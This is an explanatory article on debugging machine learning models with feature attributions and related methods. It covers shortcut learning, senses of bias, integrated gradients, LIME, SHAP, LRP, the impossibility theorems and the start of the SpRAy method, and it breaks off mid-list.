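# Using explanations to debug machine learning models and find bias in their data, inputs and design

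## What counts as a fault, and what an explanation adds to a test score

Debugging a machine learning model means finding out why it predicts wrongly, or predicts rightly for a bad reason, and fixing it. A developer can usually find the faulty line in an ordinary program, but a trained model's behaviour comes from thousands or billions of numbers that no person wrote. Developers therefore use explanations, which are information derived from the trained model that shows what its output depends on. An explanation might be a map of the pixels that counted most in one decision, or a list of the training examples behind it. Using such explanations, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2023), in *Reveal to Revise*, found skin-cancer classifiers that relied on sticking plasters and rulers in the photographs, and a model for judging the age of children's bones that relied on the letter "L" which radiologists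 place beside the hand.

### The parts of a model

A model is a function $f_\theta$ that turns an input $x$, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the word "bird". The symbol $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, which are its adjustable numbers. Training sets these numbers from examples that come with the right answer, the label $y$. The loss $L$ measures how far the model's outputs are from the labels. Hellström, Dignum and Bensch (2020), in *Bias in Machine Learning*, give its most common form as a sum of squared differences, $L(f)=\sum_i (f(x_i)-y_i)^2$, and describe training as the search for the function that minimizes this sum. The gradient guides the search. It lists the slope of the loss for each parameter, which is how much the loss would change if that parameter moved a little.

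A neural network is a stack of layers, each of which takes in numbers from the layer before and passes on new ones. A unit in a layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds a constant (the bias term) and applies a simple function to the total. The result is the unit's activation. In a convolutional network, a common design for images, a small filter slides across the picture and produces a grid of activations called a feature map. A transformer, the design behind large language models, processes its input as tokens, which are word fragments or image patches.

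### Where faults enter

Researchers have used "bug" to mean different things when talking about models. *Explanation-Based Human Debugging of NLP Models* (Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni, 2021), a survey of work on language, cites some who meant errors in the code and others who meant test errors that were especially damaging or hard to explain. It adopts the definition from *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020), under which a bug is contamination in learning or prediction that causes the model to predict incorrectly "or learn error-causing associations". A model that has learned such associations is therefore faulty even if every answer it has given so far is right.

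Adebayo and colleagues sort faults by where they arise. In their notation, $\arg\min_\theta L$ means "the parameters that make the loss smallest", $X$ and $Y$ are the training inputs and labels, and OOD ("out of distribution") describes an input unlike those in training.

| Point of entry | Example | Notation |
|---|---|---|
| Data: training inputs | Every bird appears against a blue sky | $\arg\min_\theta L(X_{\text{spurious}}, Y_{\text{train}}; \theta)$ |
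| Data: training labels | Some dogs carry the label "bird" | $\arg\min_\theta L(X_{\text{train}}, Y_{\text{wrong}}; \theta)$ |
| Model | A coding error resets the weights to their starting values | $f_{\theta_{\text{init}}}(x_{\text{test}})$ |
| Input at the time of use | The model receives a kind of image it never met in training | $f_\theta(x_{\text{OOD}})$ |

The blue sky is a shortcut, a signal that predicts the label in the collected data but has no real connection to the task. The scheme covers only models that learn from labelled examples, and Adebayo and colleagues concede that it may not neatly capture faults with several causes.

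Many such mixed faults start with choices that seem routine, such as what size to scale the images to, where to crop them, what values to use when a filter needs pixels beyond the border (padding), which tokens to include in the vocabulary, and which type of layer to use. For the bone-age model, the people who prepared the X-rays had scaled all the hands to a similar size. That enlarged the lead markers beside small hands, so the relative size of the "L" revealed the child's age. This can happen even when the labels and the original X-rays are correct.

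### Why a good test score can hide a shortcut

Developers usually check a model by shuffling the collected data, training on one part and scoring the model on the rest, the held-out test set. This exposes a model that has only memorised its examples, but not one that relies on a shortcut, because a random split puts the same accidental regularities into both parts.

Suppose a team wants to detect cows and collects photographs in which nearly all the cows stand on grass. One possible rule is to label a picture "cow" whenever it contains grass. Another is to use the animal's shape, which gives the wrong answer for, say, one photograph in ten, whatever the background.

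| Photographs | Test set from the same source | Balanced test set |
|---|---|---|
| Cow, grass | 490 | 250 |
| Cow, no grass | 10 | 250 |
| No cow, grass | 10 | 250 |
| No cow, no grass | 490 | 250 |
| **Accuracy of the grass rule** | **98%** | **50%** |
| **Accuracy of the shape rule** | **90%** | **90%** |

The grass rule scores eight points higher on the first test set, so a developer who chose by accuracy would pick the wrong rule. Training also tends to favour the grass rule, because it minimises a loss over the same kind of data. Without the 20 unusual photographs, the grass rule would score 100%, the same as a perfect detector, and adding any number of photographs like the remaining ones would not distinguish the two.

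Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, produced the effect by training a real network to tell stars from moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left of the image, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did very well on new images with the same arrangement but no better than guessing when the shapes moved. It had learned to use position, though it could also have used shape or, because the moons were smaller, the number of white pixels. It relied on position partly because it connected every unit to every pixel; convolutional layers make it harder for a model to use location. Geirhos and colleagues also describe a pneumonia detector that worked on X-rays from the hospitals in its training data but did surprisingly badly elsewhere. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token on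 the scan, and based its predictions largely on that hospital's rate of pneumonia.

Researchers often call this a Clever Hans effect, after a horse that Wilhelm von Osten, a German mathematics teacher, exhibited in the early 1900s. Von Osten presented Hans as able to read, count and calculate, and Hans answered by tapping a hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst, in *Clever Hans* (1907), had the horse tap out numbers shown on cards. Hans got 98% of 42 answers right when the questioner knew the number, but only 8% of 49 when the questioner did not. In trials with large blinders, he scored 89% when he could see the questioner and 6% when he could not. The cue was a slight upward jerk of the head, which questioners made without realizing it when the taps reached the right number. Pfungst reported that anyone who knew the signs could control the horse's answers by giving them on purpose. Like the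 team with the cow photographs, a spectator who saw only questioners who knew the answer and stood in plain view could not tell from Hans's score whether he was calculating, however many shows they watched.

A balanced test set exposes the grass rule without an explanation, and Geirhos and colleagues want tests on systematically different data to become standard practice. But someone has to think of grass before they can build that balanced set. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, give the example of natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. Popular datasets for the task let models get the answer right from only one sentence of the pair, and researchers found and addressed the problem through trial and error with carefully chosen inputs. An explanation can suggest a possible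 fault to test for. It can also distinguish between two models that behave identically on the test when one uses a sound method and the other a brittle one.

Findings differ on how well explanations do this in practice. Adebayo and colleagues found in 2020 that heat maps picked out a planted background, but Adebayo (2022), in *Towards Effective Tools for Debugging Machine Learning Models*, concluded that current methods struggle to detect reliance on spurious signals.

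An explanation can be ambiguous in the same way as the score. Lee and colleagues imagine a model that translates English into Spanish, trained on data in which every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. A unit inside the model pushes the output towards the masculine "el". On sentences like those in training, the unit is active whenever a doctor appears, so it could equally well represent "doctor" (in which case the model is inferring gender from profession) or "male" (in which case it is not). Only sentences about female doctors or men who are not doctors can show which it represents. This is partly why Lee and colleagues ask that claims drawn from explanations be falsifiable, hold up outside the data that suggested them, and predict something new.

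### Senses of "bias"

The word "bias" has several technical meanings besides the everyday one. One harmless meaning is the bias term, the $b$ in $y' = b + w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots$. Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* gives the example of an amusement park that charges 2 euros for entry and half a euro for each hour inside, where the 2 euros are the bias term.

Inductive bias is a learning method's preference for some functions over others. Every method needs one, because infinitely many functions fit any finite set of examples and most of them are useless on new data. Geirhos and colleagues trace it to the architecture, the training data, the loss and the procedure that minimises the loss. In statistics, by contrast, bias means systematic error. The US standards institute NIST (2022) distinguishes this from random error, which may distort any single result but balances out on average.

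Then there is bias against groups of people. US courts, as NIST describes them, distinguish disparate treatment, where a decision treats someone worse because of a protected trait such as race or sex, from disparate impact, where a rule that looks neutral falls harder on one group. Hellström and colleagues give names to the ways such bias gets into a model:

- historical bias, when the data faithfully record an unfair world;
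- sampling bias, when some groups or situations are over- or under-represented;
- annotator bias, when the people who write the labels pass on their prejudices;
- specification bias, which lies in the designers' choice of inputs and outputs.

They use "model bias" only for bias that appears in the finished model. One way to test for it is to require the same error rate in two groups, $P(\hat{Y}\neq y \mid A=0)=P(\hat{Y}\neq y \mid A=1)$, where $\hat{Y}$ is the prediction and $A$ marks the group. Many such conditions exist, and some conflict, so a model cannot meet them all. COMPAS, a program for bail and sentencing decisions, is biased under some conditions and fair under others. Conditions of this type also treat the recorded labels as correct. If the labels are a bank's past loan decisions, a model can pass the test by reproducing those decisions exactly, which makes it as prejudiced as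 the bank.

These senses of bias overlap in practice. In an example from Hellström and colleagues, every photograph of a snowmobile also contains snow. The data then have a sampling bias, the snow becomes a shortcut, and the classifier is biased against snowmobiles indoors. Cases like this and the social ones both involve a systematic skew in what the model computes, towards a part of the image, a kind of input or a group of people.

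### The debugging loop

*Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning* (2022) lists four kinds of explanation in use for this work, and language models supply a fifth:

- **Feature attribution**: a score for each part of an input that states how much it contributed to one output. Drawn over an image, it is a heat map.
- **Example attribution**: a score for each training example, often its influence, the estimated change in a prediction if training had left that example out or given it more weight.
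- **Rule**: an if-then statement that describes what the model does over some range of inputs.
- **Concept attribution**: a score for an idea that a person can name, such as "stripes", which researchers often represent as a direction in the network's activations.
- **Stated reasoning**: the text in which a language model sets out its steps before it answers.

An explanation can be local, explaining one prediction, or global, explaining the whole model. Most of the studies that Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni surveyed used local explanations. These give more detail, but someone has to go through them one example at a time.

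An explanation of any kind is only the first step in debugging. The developer uses it to form a hypothesis about the cause, tests the hypothesis with an intervention, repairs the model and checks again. *From Attribution to Action* (Labarta, Dreyer and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for the steps up to and including the test. In one example, CLIP, a model that matches images with text, favours "nurse" over "doctor" for a picture, and a component inside the network that responds to women ranks among the top contributors. This is only grounds for suspicion, because a component can rank highly without causing the prediction. The user therefore sets the component's activation to zero, runs the model again and checks whether the prediction changes. Even a changed prediction doesn't quite prove the hypothesis. All eight practitioners interviewed for the paper managed to correct the model's errors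 this way, including in cases where they had not worked out what was wrong.

An intervention can also change the input. Pahde and colleagues inserted the text "Clever Hans" into some of the training images for one class of skin lesion. A network trained on these images was 86.9% accurate on the original test set, but only 19.1% accurate when every test image contained the text. In the same comparison for sticking plasters, which were already in the data, accuracy dropped from 80.1% to 71.5%, though a pasted plaster may cover part of the lesion, which could explain some of the drop.

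The intervention has to do what the tester thinks it does. Von Osten at first agreed only to blinders that were too small, and in 39 of 108 trials Pfungst could not tell whether Hans had seen the questioner. Hans answered 72% of those 39 correctly. Von Osten had counted such trials as ones in which Hans could not see the questioner, which made it look as if Hans needed no visual signs.

Some versions of the loop skip the separate test and rely on human judgement. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni describe a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts by topic and relied on irrelevant words. Crowd workers looked at the words that had most influenced ten predictions and marked those that should not have counted. The researchers then deleted the marked words from the training data and retrained the model. They ran three rounds of this process, and the model generalised better after each one. Using crowd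 workers is reasonable when a lay person can see that a word has nothing to do with the topic, but developers working with medical records would need doctors to mark the words.

Human feedback of this sort cannot fix some faults, even with better explanations. *Toward a Unified Framework for Debugging Concept-based Models* (2021) names three: badly chosen training settings, a model too small for its task, and training that fails to converge. To fix these, the developer has to change the design or the training procedure.

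## How feature attributions are computed, and where they go wrong

Feature attribution methods define contribution to the output differently, so they calculate scores differently. For the same model and photograph, one method can give a suspicious object a score of zero while another gives it half the credit, even when both are calculated correctly.

Suppose a classifier looks for horses, and many of the horse photographs in its training data carry a photographer's tag in one corner. Let "tag" be 1 when the tag is there and 0 when it isn't, and let "horse" work the same way. The classifier computes

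$$f=\min(1,\ \text{tag}+\text{horse})$$

Either a horse or a tag is enough for the top score of 1, and having both doesn't raise it. The classifier is faulty because it will report a horse in any tagged photograph. The developer doesn't know the formula and has only the output of 1 for a single photograph, which contains both a horse and a tag. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) uses a two-input network of this kind to show how some attribution methods fail.

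### Gradients and occlusion

Training uses the slope of the loss for each parameter. For attribution, the developer instead computes the slope of the output for each input feature:

$$A_i=\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}$$

A large slope means that a small change in the feature, such as a slightly brighter pixel, would change the output a lot. The method takes little compute because one backward pass through the network gives the slopes for all the pixels. A common variant multiplies each slope by the feature's value. In a linear model, that product is exactly what the feature adds to the output.

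In the horse photograph, tag + horse is 2, past the point where $f$ levels off at 1. Fading either the tag or the horse slightly leaves the output at 1, so both gradients are 0. Researchers call this saturation. A developer who took zero to mean "unused" would wrongly conclude that the model relies on neither.

Occlusion covers one part of the input, for instance with a grey patch, and measures the drop in the output:

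$$A_i=f(x)-f(x\text{ without }i)$$

With the tag removed, the horse alone still gives 1, and with the horse removed, the tag alone does too, so both scores are again 0. This zero is more dangerous for debugging because the developer actually deleted the tag and saw the output stay the same. This photograph would get the same output without its tag, but the model does not ignore tags. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) reports the same problem in text. A procedure that removed words one at a time did poorly at recovering the words that decision trees relied on, because changing a single word often had no effect.

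### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, get around saturation by collecting gradients along a path. The developer picks a baseline input $x'$ that stands for the absence of any signal, such as a black image, and moves in a straight line from it to the real input $x$:

$$A_i=(x_i-x_i')\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

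Here $\alpha$ is the fraction of the path covered. In the example, the tag and the horse fade in together from 0, and the output is $\min(1, 2\alpha)$. The slope for each is 1 until $\alpha$ reaches one half and 0 after that, so the integral is 0.5 and each gets a score of 0.5.

The scores add up to $f(x)-f(x')$, here $1-0$, a property called completeness. Developers can use this property to check the calculation. Software replaces the integral with a sum over a number of steps, and Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps are usually enough to come within 5%. If the scores don't add up to the difference in output, the developer should use more steps.

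The method has found real faults. In a network that classified questions by the type of answer required, the name "charles" counted as evidence for a yes/no question. In a chemistry network, several atoms of one molecule had identical scores although they had different neighbours. Sundararajan and colleagues found that the network's design did not fully combine atom features with atom-pair features, so it could not tell such atoms apart.

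### LIME

Ribeiro and colleagues' method, LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), needs no access to the inside of the model. It cuts a photograph into patches of similar pixels, or a text into words, and makes many copies with random parts switched off. It runs the model on every copy and fits a linear formula $g(z)=w_0+\sum_i w_i z_i$ to the outputs, where $z_i$ is 1 if the copy keeps part $i$ and 0 if not. The weights $w_i$ are the attribution. The fit minimises

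$$\sum_z \pi(z)\,\big(f(z)-g(z)\big)^2,\qquad \pi(z)=\exp\!\big(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2\big)$$

where $D$ is the distance between the copy and the original, and $\sigma$ sets how fast a copy loses weight as it gets less similar. LIME also caps the number of parts in the formula, so that a person can read it.

The horse photograph has four possible copies, with outputs 1 (both parts kept), 1 (tag only), 1 (horse only) and 0 (neither). No linear formula fits all four. If the copies count equally, the best fit gives the tag and the horse 0.5 each. If copies with more parts removed count less, $D^2$ is the number of parts removed, and each copy occurs equally often, then each part scores $q/(1+q)$ with $q=e^{-1/\sigma^2}$. This is 0.27 for $\sigma=1$ and 0.02 for $\sigma=0.5$. A small $\sigma$ gives nearly the same answer as occlusion, so the software's setting for $\sigma$ can determine whether the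 tag looks suspicious.

The choice of which parts of the input to score matters too. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned pictures "retro". No list of image patches can explain that label, because the sepia tone is in all of them.

### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it together. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, applied them to models under the name SHAP. Let $F$ be the set of features and $v(S)$ the model's output when it has only the features in $S$. The score of feature $i$ is

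$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]$$

This amounts to adding the features one at a time in every possible order and averaging the change in output when feature $i$ is added. Whichever of the tag and the horse comes first raises the output from 0 to 1, and the other adds nothing, so each gets an average of 0.5.

Lundberg and Lee proved that Shapley values are the only attributions that add up in this way and have three properties: the scores and the starting value sum to the output, absent features get zero, and a feature's score never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes more. They also showed which weights make LIME's fit return Shapley values. An exact calculation has to include every subset of features, so for images the software works with samples or with blocks of pixels.

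The formula does not specify what it means for a model to lack a feature. Lundberg and Lee define $v(S)$ as the average output over inputs that share the known features, and then often simplify by treating the features as independent. This choice can affect whether the scores reveal a shortcut. Suppose half the training photographs have both a tag and a horse and the other half have neither. Under the original definition, the faulty classifier gets 0.25 for the tag and 0.25 for the horse, because the average output is already 0.5 before any feature is known. A sound classifier that uses only the horse gets the same scores, since a tag guarantees a horse in these data. If the software treats the features as independent, the sound classifier gets 0 for the tag and 0.5 for the horse, while the faulty one's scores stay the same. Independence is therefore the better assumption for this kind of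 debugging, but it requires running the model on combinations that never occurred in training, such as a tag without a horse.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the output and divides it among the units of the network, one layer at a time, until it reaches the pixels. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, define it by a conservation rule. The relevance $R$ in every layer must add up to the output:

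$$f(x)=\dots=\sum_d R_d^{(l+1)}=\sum_d R_d^{(l)}=\dots=\sum_d R_d^{(1)}$$

Many divisions obey this rule, including some that make no sense as explanations. Bach and colleagues therefore suggest that unit $k$ pass its relevance back in proportion to what each unit $i$ sent it, which is the activation $a_i$ times the weight $w_{ik}$:

$$R_{i\leftarrow k}=R_k\,\frac{a_i w_{ik}}{\sum_h a_h w_{hk}}$$

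The sum in the denominator can be close to zero. A common remedy is to add a constant $\varepsilon$ with the same sign as the sum, as *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* does for networks that classify tissue slides. The constant absorbs some of the relevance, so relevance is only approximately conserved. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019) lists several other rules, which differ in how many pixels they mark and how much negative evidence they show.

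Applying LRP to the horse classifier requires knowing how the network computes $f$. A ReLU unit passes on a positive number and turns a negative one into 0. One network could compute $\text{ReLU}(\text{tag}+\text{horse})-\text{ReLU}(\text{tag}+\text{horse}-1)$. When the tag and the horse are both present, the two units have activations of 2 and 1, so the output's relevance of 1 splits into $+2$ and $-1$. Each unit divides its share equally between its two inputs, so the tag and the horse get $1-0.5=0.5$ each. Shrikumar and colleagues draw a network that computes the same $f$ as $1-\text{ReLU}(1-\text{tag}-\text{horse})$. Its only hidden unit has an activation of 0 for this photograph. With $\varepsilon$ in the denominator, LRP passes no relevance back through that unit, so the tag and the horse both get 0.

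Sundararajan and colleagues regard this as a defect. They require "implementation invariance", meaning that two networks with the same output for every possible input should get the same attributions, and they show a pair of such networks for which LRP gives different attributions. DeepLIFT, which Shrikumar and colleagues proposed, compares each unit's activation with its activation on a reference input. It gives 0.5 each for the network with the silent unit, but it also violates implementation invariance in other cases.

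### From scores to a diagnosis

A score of 0.5 at least gives the developer reason to suspect the tag. But the developer can't infer from it how the tag alone would affect the output, because quite different models get the same score. The table compares three such models on the photograph with both tag and horse, using 0 as the baseline. Each score applies equally to the tag and to the horse.

| Model | Gradient | Removing one | Integrated gradients, Shapley | Output for a tag without a horse |
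|---|---|---|---|---|
| min(1, tag + horse): either is enough | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| (tag + horse)/2: each adds half | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| tag × horse: needs both | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

Gradients and occlusion distinguish these three models from one another, but they can't distinguish the faulty one from a useless model that outputs 1 for every picture, because both score 0 on each method. The test in the last column can tell them apart. The developer pastes the tag into a photograph that has no horse and runs the model again. If the output jumps from 0 to 1, the tag is enough to produce a false "horse". To check that the tag causes the change, rather than any patch in that corner, the developer can paste in a blank patch of the same size and compare the outputs.

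Another option is to score groups of features together. Removing both the tag and the horse lowers the output by the full 1, which removing either alone did not reveal. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that when the features in a group are correlated, scores for single features cannot represent even some very simple functions, while scores for groups can.

### The husky and the wolf

Even an accurate attribution is useful only if a person draws the right conclusion from it. Ribeiro and colleagues tested this with a deliberately bad classifier. They hand-picked 20 training photographs so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, then fitted a logistic regression classifier to features from an early layer of Google's Inception network. On 60 further photographs, it predicted "wolf" when there was snow or a light background at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise, whatever the animal looked like.

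The subjects were 27 graduate students who had each taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They first saw ten photographs with the classifier's predictions, eight of which were right. In the other two, the classifier mistook a husky on snow for a wolf and a wolf without snow for a husky. The students said whether they would trust the classifier in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same ten photographs with LIME explanations, which highlighted the patches that led to each prediction, and answered again. Three independent evaluators read the answers and decided by majority whether each student had mentioned snow or the background.

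| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

Nearly half of the students had thought of snow before they saw any explanation, though all of those students had guessed at other patterns as well. The experiment had no group that looked at the photographs twice without explanations, so part of the change may come from the second look. The case was also easy because the shortcut covered a large area, had a familiar name, and had caused both of the mistakes the students were shown.

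In another experiment, explanations helped people choose the better of two models even though it had lower test accuracy. Both models classified newsgroup posts as "atheism" or "Christianity". The first was trained on the raw posts, where the header word "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, almost always under atheism. The second was trained on a cleaned version. On held-out posts, the first scored 94.0% and the second 88.6%, but on web pages about the same subjects they scored 57.3% and 69.0%. Crowd workers who weren't machine learning experts saw each model's most important words for a few posts, and they were good at picking the model that did better on the web pages.

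### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Both experiments had an obvious fault for people to recognise. It is harder to judge whether a developer can rely on the score itself, and *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2024) proves that scores from two of the most popular methods are often unreliable.

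The theorems cover every method that is both complete and linear, including integrated gradients and SHAP. A method is complete if its scores add up to the model's output minus the average output over the baseline. It is linear if, when a model is a sum of functions that each use one feature, each feature gets the score it would get if its function were the whole model.

The developer wants to know how the model responds when feature $j$ moves by at most $\delta$ from its present value. The theorems make two assumptions:

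- The feature can vary continuously around its present value, and part of the baseline lies outside the range $\pm\delta$.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to include functions that follow any chosen pattern inside that range and are made of straight pieces outside it. Neural networks of moderate size satisfy this.

Under these assumptions, for any behaviour inside the range and any number $\phi$, some model has exactly that behaviour and gets the score $\phi$. With a single feature and a single baseline point $x'$, for example, completeness forces the score to equal $f(x)-f(x')$. Changing the model near $x'$ can then give the score any value while leaving the model near $x$ untouched. The score can therefore be large even if the model is flat around $x$, or zero even if it is steep there.

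It follows that no test based on these scores can tell two kinds of local behaviour apart for every model. Let sensitivity be the test's worst-case chance of catching a model that does respond to the feature, and specificity its worst-case chance of clearing one that does not. The theorem says

$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}$$

If a test based on feature attributions flags 90% of the models that have the behavior it looks for, it can clear at most 10% of the models that don't. A developer could do as well by flagging 90% of models at random, without examining them. So an attribution score of zero does not prove that the model ignores a feature, and a positive score does not prove that raising the feature raises the output.

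This is a worst-case result, and the scores might be more reliable on trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets, and tested whether the scores could identify features to which the output was sensitive. SHAP and integrated gradients came close to random guessing in almost every case. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tables, but every method was near chance on images. The image test was severe because it treated single pixels as features, while a tag or a patch of snow covers hundreds. The theorem also doesn't strictly apply to a question like "what if the tag were gone?" when the baseline is the picture without the tag, because the baseline then lies inside the range in question, but the three models in the table above show that the score can be ambiguous even then.

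Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, extend the limit to other methods, for models of tabular data. They consider all the functions that the model might be, given its type and its prediction for one input. An explanation of that prediction is informative if keeping only the functions that match it narrows down what the model could predict on some random sample of other inputs. For differentiable functions in general, the gradient at one point is uninformative, because the function's slope can change sharply right beside that point. SHAP is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth. Any finite number of such explanations is also uninformative, so averaging the scores of many examples doesn't help. The same methods become informative once the developer knows that the model is simple enough, for example that its gradient can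 change only slowly or that its trees are shallow.

Günther and colleagues still consider explanations a helpful heuristic for tasks such as debugging, where an occasional wrong lead may do little harm, but they object to relying on them in legal or safety-critical decisions. Their theorem is a minor concern for a debugger who tests each lead.

Direct testing escapes the impossibility result because it looks at the behaviour in question. Bilodeau and colleagues analyse a simple version. The developer runs the model $n$ times with random values of the feature within the range $\delta$, and reports dependence if the output ever changes by more than $\varepsilon$. If the output can change at most $L$ times as fast as the feature, this test never accuses an innocent model, and its chance of catching a guilty one is

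$$1-\Big(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\Big)^n$$

For one pixel, with $L=1$, a 5% range and a 1% change in output, five runs give a 92% chance. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together. For a watermark of ten pixels, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a chance of over 90% takes roughly 20,000 runs, because the search covers every way the ten pixels might change. A developer who already suspects a particular tag can instead paste it into a few hundred pictures, so an attribution that merely suggests the tag can still save a lot of work.

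### The choice of baseline

In the horse example, the score of 0.5 depends on comparing the photograph with an empty one. If half the training photographs have a tag and half have a horse, the average input is tag = 0.5 and horse = 0.5, where $f$ is already 1. The output stays at 1 all the way from that baseline to the photograph, so integrated gradients give both the tag and the horse a score of 0. With a black baseline, the factor $(x_i-x_i')$ in the formula is zero for every black pixel, so a black tag gets a score of 0 however much the model relies on it.

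Neither baseline is wrong in itself. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) points out that an explicit baseline can be an advantage because it makes clear which question the developer is asking. Asking why a photograph scores higher than an empty one is different from asking why it scores higher than the average. The paper also warns against baselines that could never occur, such as an average state that a physical system never reaches, because the model has learned nothing about them.

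Developers can't count on faithfulness, a standard measure meant to capture how well attribution scores match a model's behaviour, to choose a baseline. *OperatorSHAP* (2026) computed Shapley values for networks that predict physical processes such as flow through porous material. For one sample, a zero baseline and a mean baseline gave very different attributions, but their measured faithfulness did not differ meaningfully.

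One remedy is to average over many baselines. *FRInGe* (2026) reviews several versions of this, including Expected Gradients, which draws its baselines from the data. It also covers a particle physics study in which averaging over background events gave more meaningful scores than a baseline of zero. Averaging makes the result less dependent on one arbitrary image, though the developer still has to decide which images to draw from. If the developer suspects that the model relies on a tag, the most useful baselines are photographs with neither a horse nor a tag.

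Occlusion involves a similar choice, since something has to replace the hidden part of the input. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026) reports that attributions for models that detect floods in satellite radar images change with the occlusion settings. The patch size also limits how much detail a developer can see. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) compared heat maps for the same photographs. Occlusion with a patch of 32 by 32 pixels showed only coarse regions. Integrated gradients marked single pixels, with a lot of evidence both for and against the prediction, and LRP marked whole features with less negative evidence.

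### When methods disagree

Of the data scientists interviewed for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), 84% had met contradictory explanations in their daily work. Such a disagreement doesn't necessarily mean that one of the methods is broken, and methods that agree can still mislead. In the horse example, gradients and occlusion both give 0, which would lead the developer to overlook the tag. The 0.5 from Shapley values differs only because they measure something else.

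According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a disagreement between attribution methods is informative only if the methods use the same baseline, the same way of removing features and the same path between baseline and input. The paper recommends that developers first check whether both methods explain the same output number and divide the input into the same parts, then compare how they handle missing features. *GRANITE* (2026) traces the remaining differences to features that act jointly and features that are correlated. It splits the data into regions where these effects are small, so that the methods agree within each region.

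Attribution methods can disagree even when they use the same baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of the function $\min(x_1,x_2)$ with a baseline of zero and the input $x_1=1$, $x_2=3$. Integrated gradients assign the whole output of 1 to $x_1$, because $x_1$ is the smaller number along the path from the baseline to the input. Shapley values assign 0.5 to each. Sundararajan and colleagues call preferring one over the other "somewhat subjective". The two answers suggest different experiments to someone debugging a model, and both experiments take little effort to run.

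Attribution methods can also mislead when they agree. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2026) collects proofs that gradients, LRP, LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients all assign importance to "suppressor" variables, which have no statistical link to the label but help the model cancel out noise. For example, a skin-cancer model might measure the brightness of a lesion and subtract the brightness of the surrounding skin to correct for the lighting. The heat map will mark the surrounding skin, and a developer may mistake the correction for a shortcut. An intervention test that changes only that skin would also change the output, which confirms that the model depends on the skin but not that the dependence is harmful. Photographs taken under different lighting can distinguish a correction from a shortcut, because only a correction would keep the model accurate on them.

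Günther and colleagues note that developers can also build a model so that its attributions hide a bias. A heat map that shows no bias is therefore weak evidence of an unbiased model if whoever supplies it has an interest in the result.

Attributions may also differ because the models themselves differ. Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, compared models with identical predictions on 24 datasets and found that their attributions could differ substantially, especially between different types of model, such as decision trees and linear models. *Signal or noise?* (2026) found the same within a single type. Networks that read electrocardiograms, trained on the same data from different random starting points, were all accurate, but their attribution maps had an average correlation of only 0.52. The correlation was only 0.57 even for recognising a normal heart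 rhythm, where few parts of the signal should matter. The paper takes this as a reason to doubt the maps, but equally accurate networks can compute different functions, so some of the maps may differ because the networks rely on different parts of the signal. A developer who finds that a network doesn't rely on a shortcut therefore has to check again after retraining it, even if the data and accuracy are the same.

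## Finding shortcuts across a whole dataset

A heat map explains one prediction, and someone has to inspect it. PASCAL VOC 2007, a dataset long used to compare image classifiers, has 9,963 photographs and 20 object classes, so checking one classifier completely could require up to 199,260 maps. In practice, people look at a sample. If a shortcut occurs in a fifth of a class's photographs, a random sample of ten maps from that class will include no example of it about 11% of the time. If it occurs in one photograph out of a hundred, a sample of a hundred maps will include no example about 37% of the time.

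Averaging all the maps for a class takes less work. It reveals a shortcut that is always in the same place, but dilutes one that moves around or occurs in only some of the images.

### Spectral Relevance Analysis

Sebastian Lapuschkin and colleagues took another route in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*. Their method, Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), sorts the maps into groups of similar ones, so that a person only has to look at a few examples from each group:

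1. Compute a heat map for every image of one class, using layer-wise relevance propagation.
2. Shrink each map to a grid of 20 by 20 cells by adding up the relevance in each cell. Every map is now a list of 400 numbers.
3. Build a similarity graph. Two maps get a link if either one is among the other's $k$ nearest neighbours, where $k$ is the logarithm of the number of maps.
4. Compute the eigenvalues of the graph's Laplacian, a matrix that records the links, and look for a gap between them. The gap shows how many groups there are.
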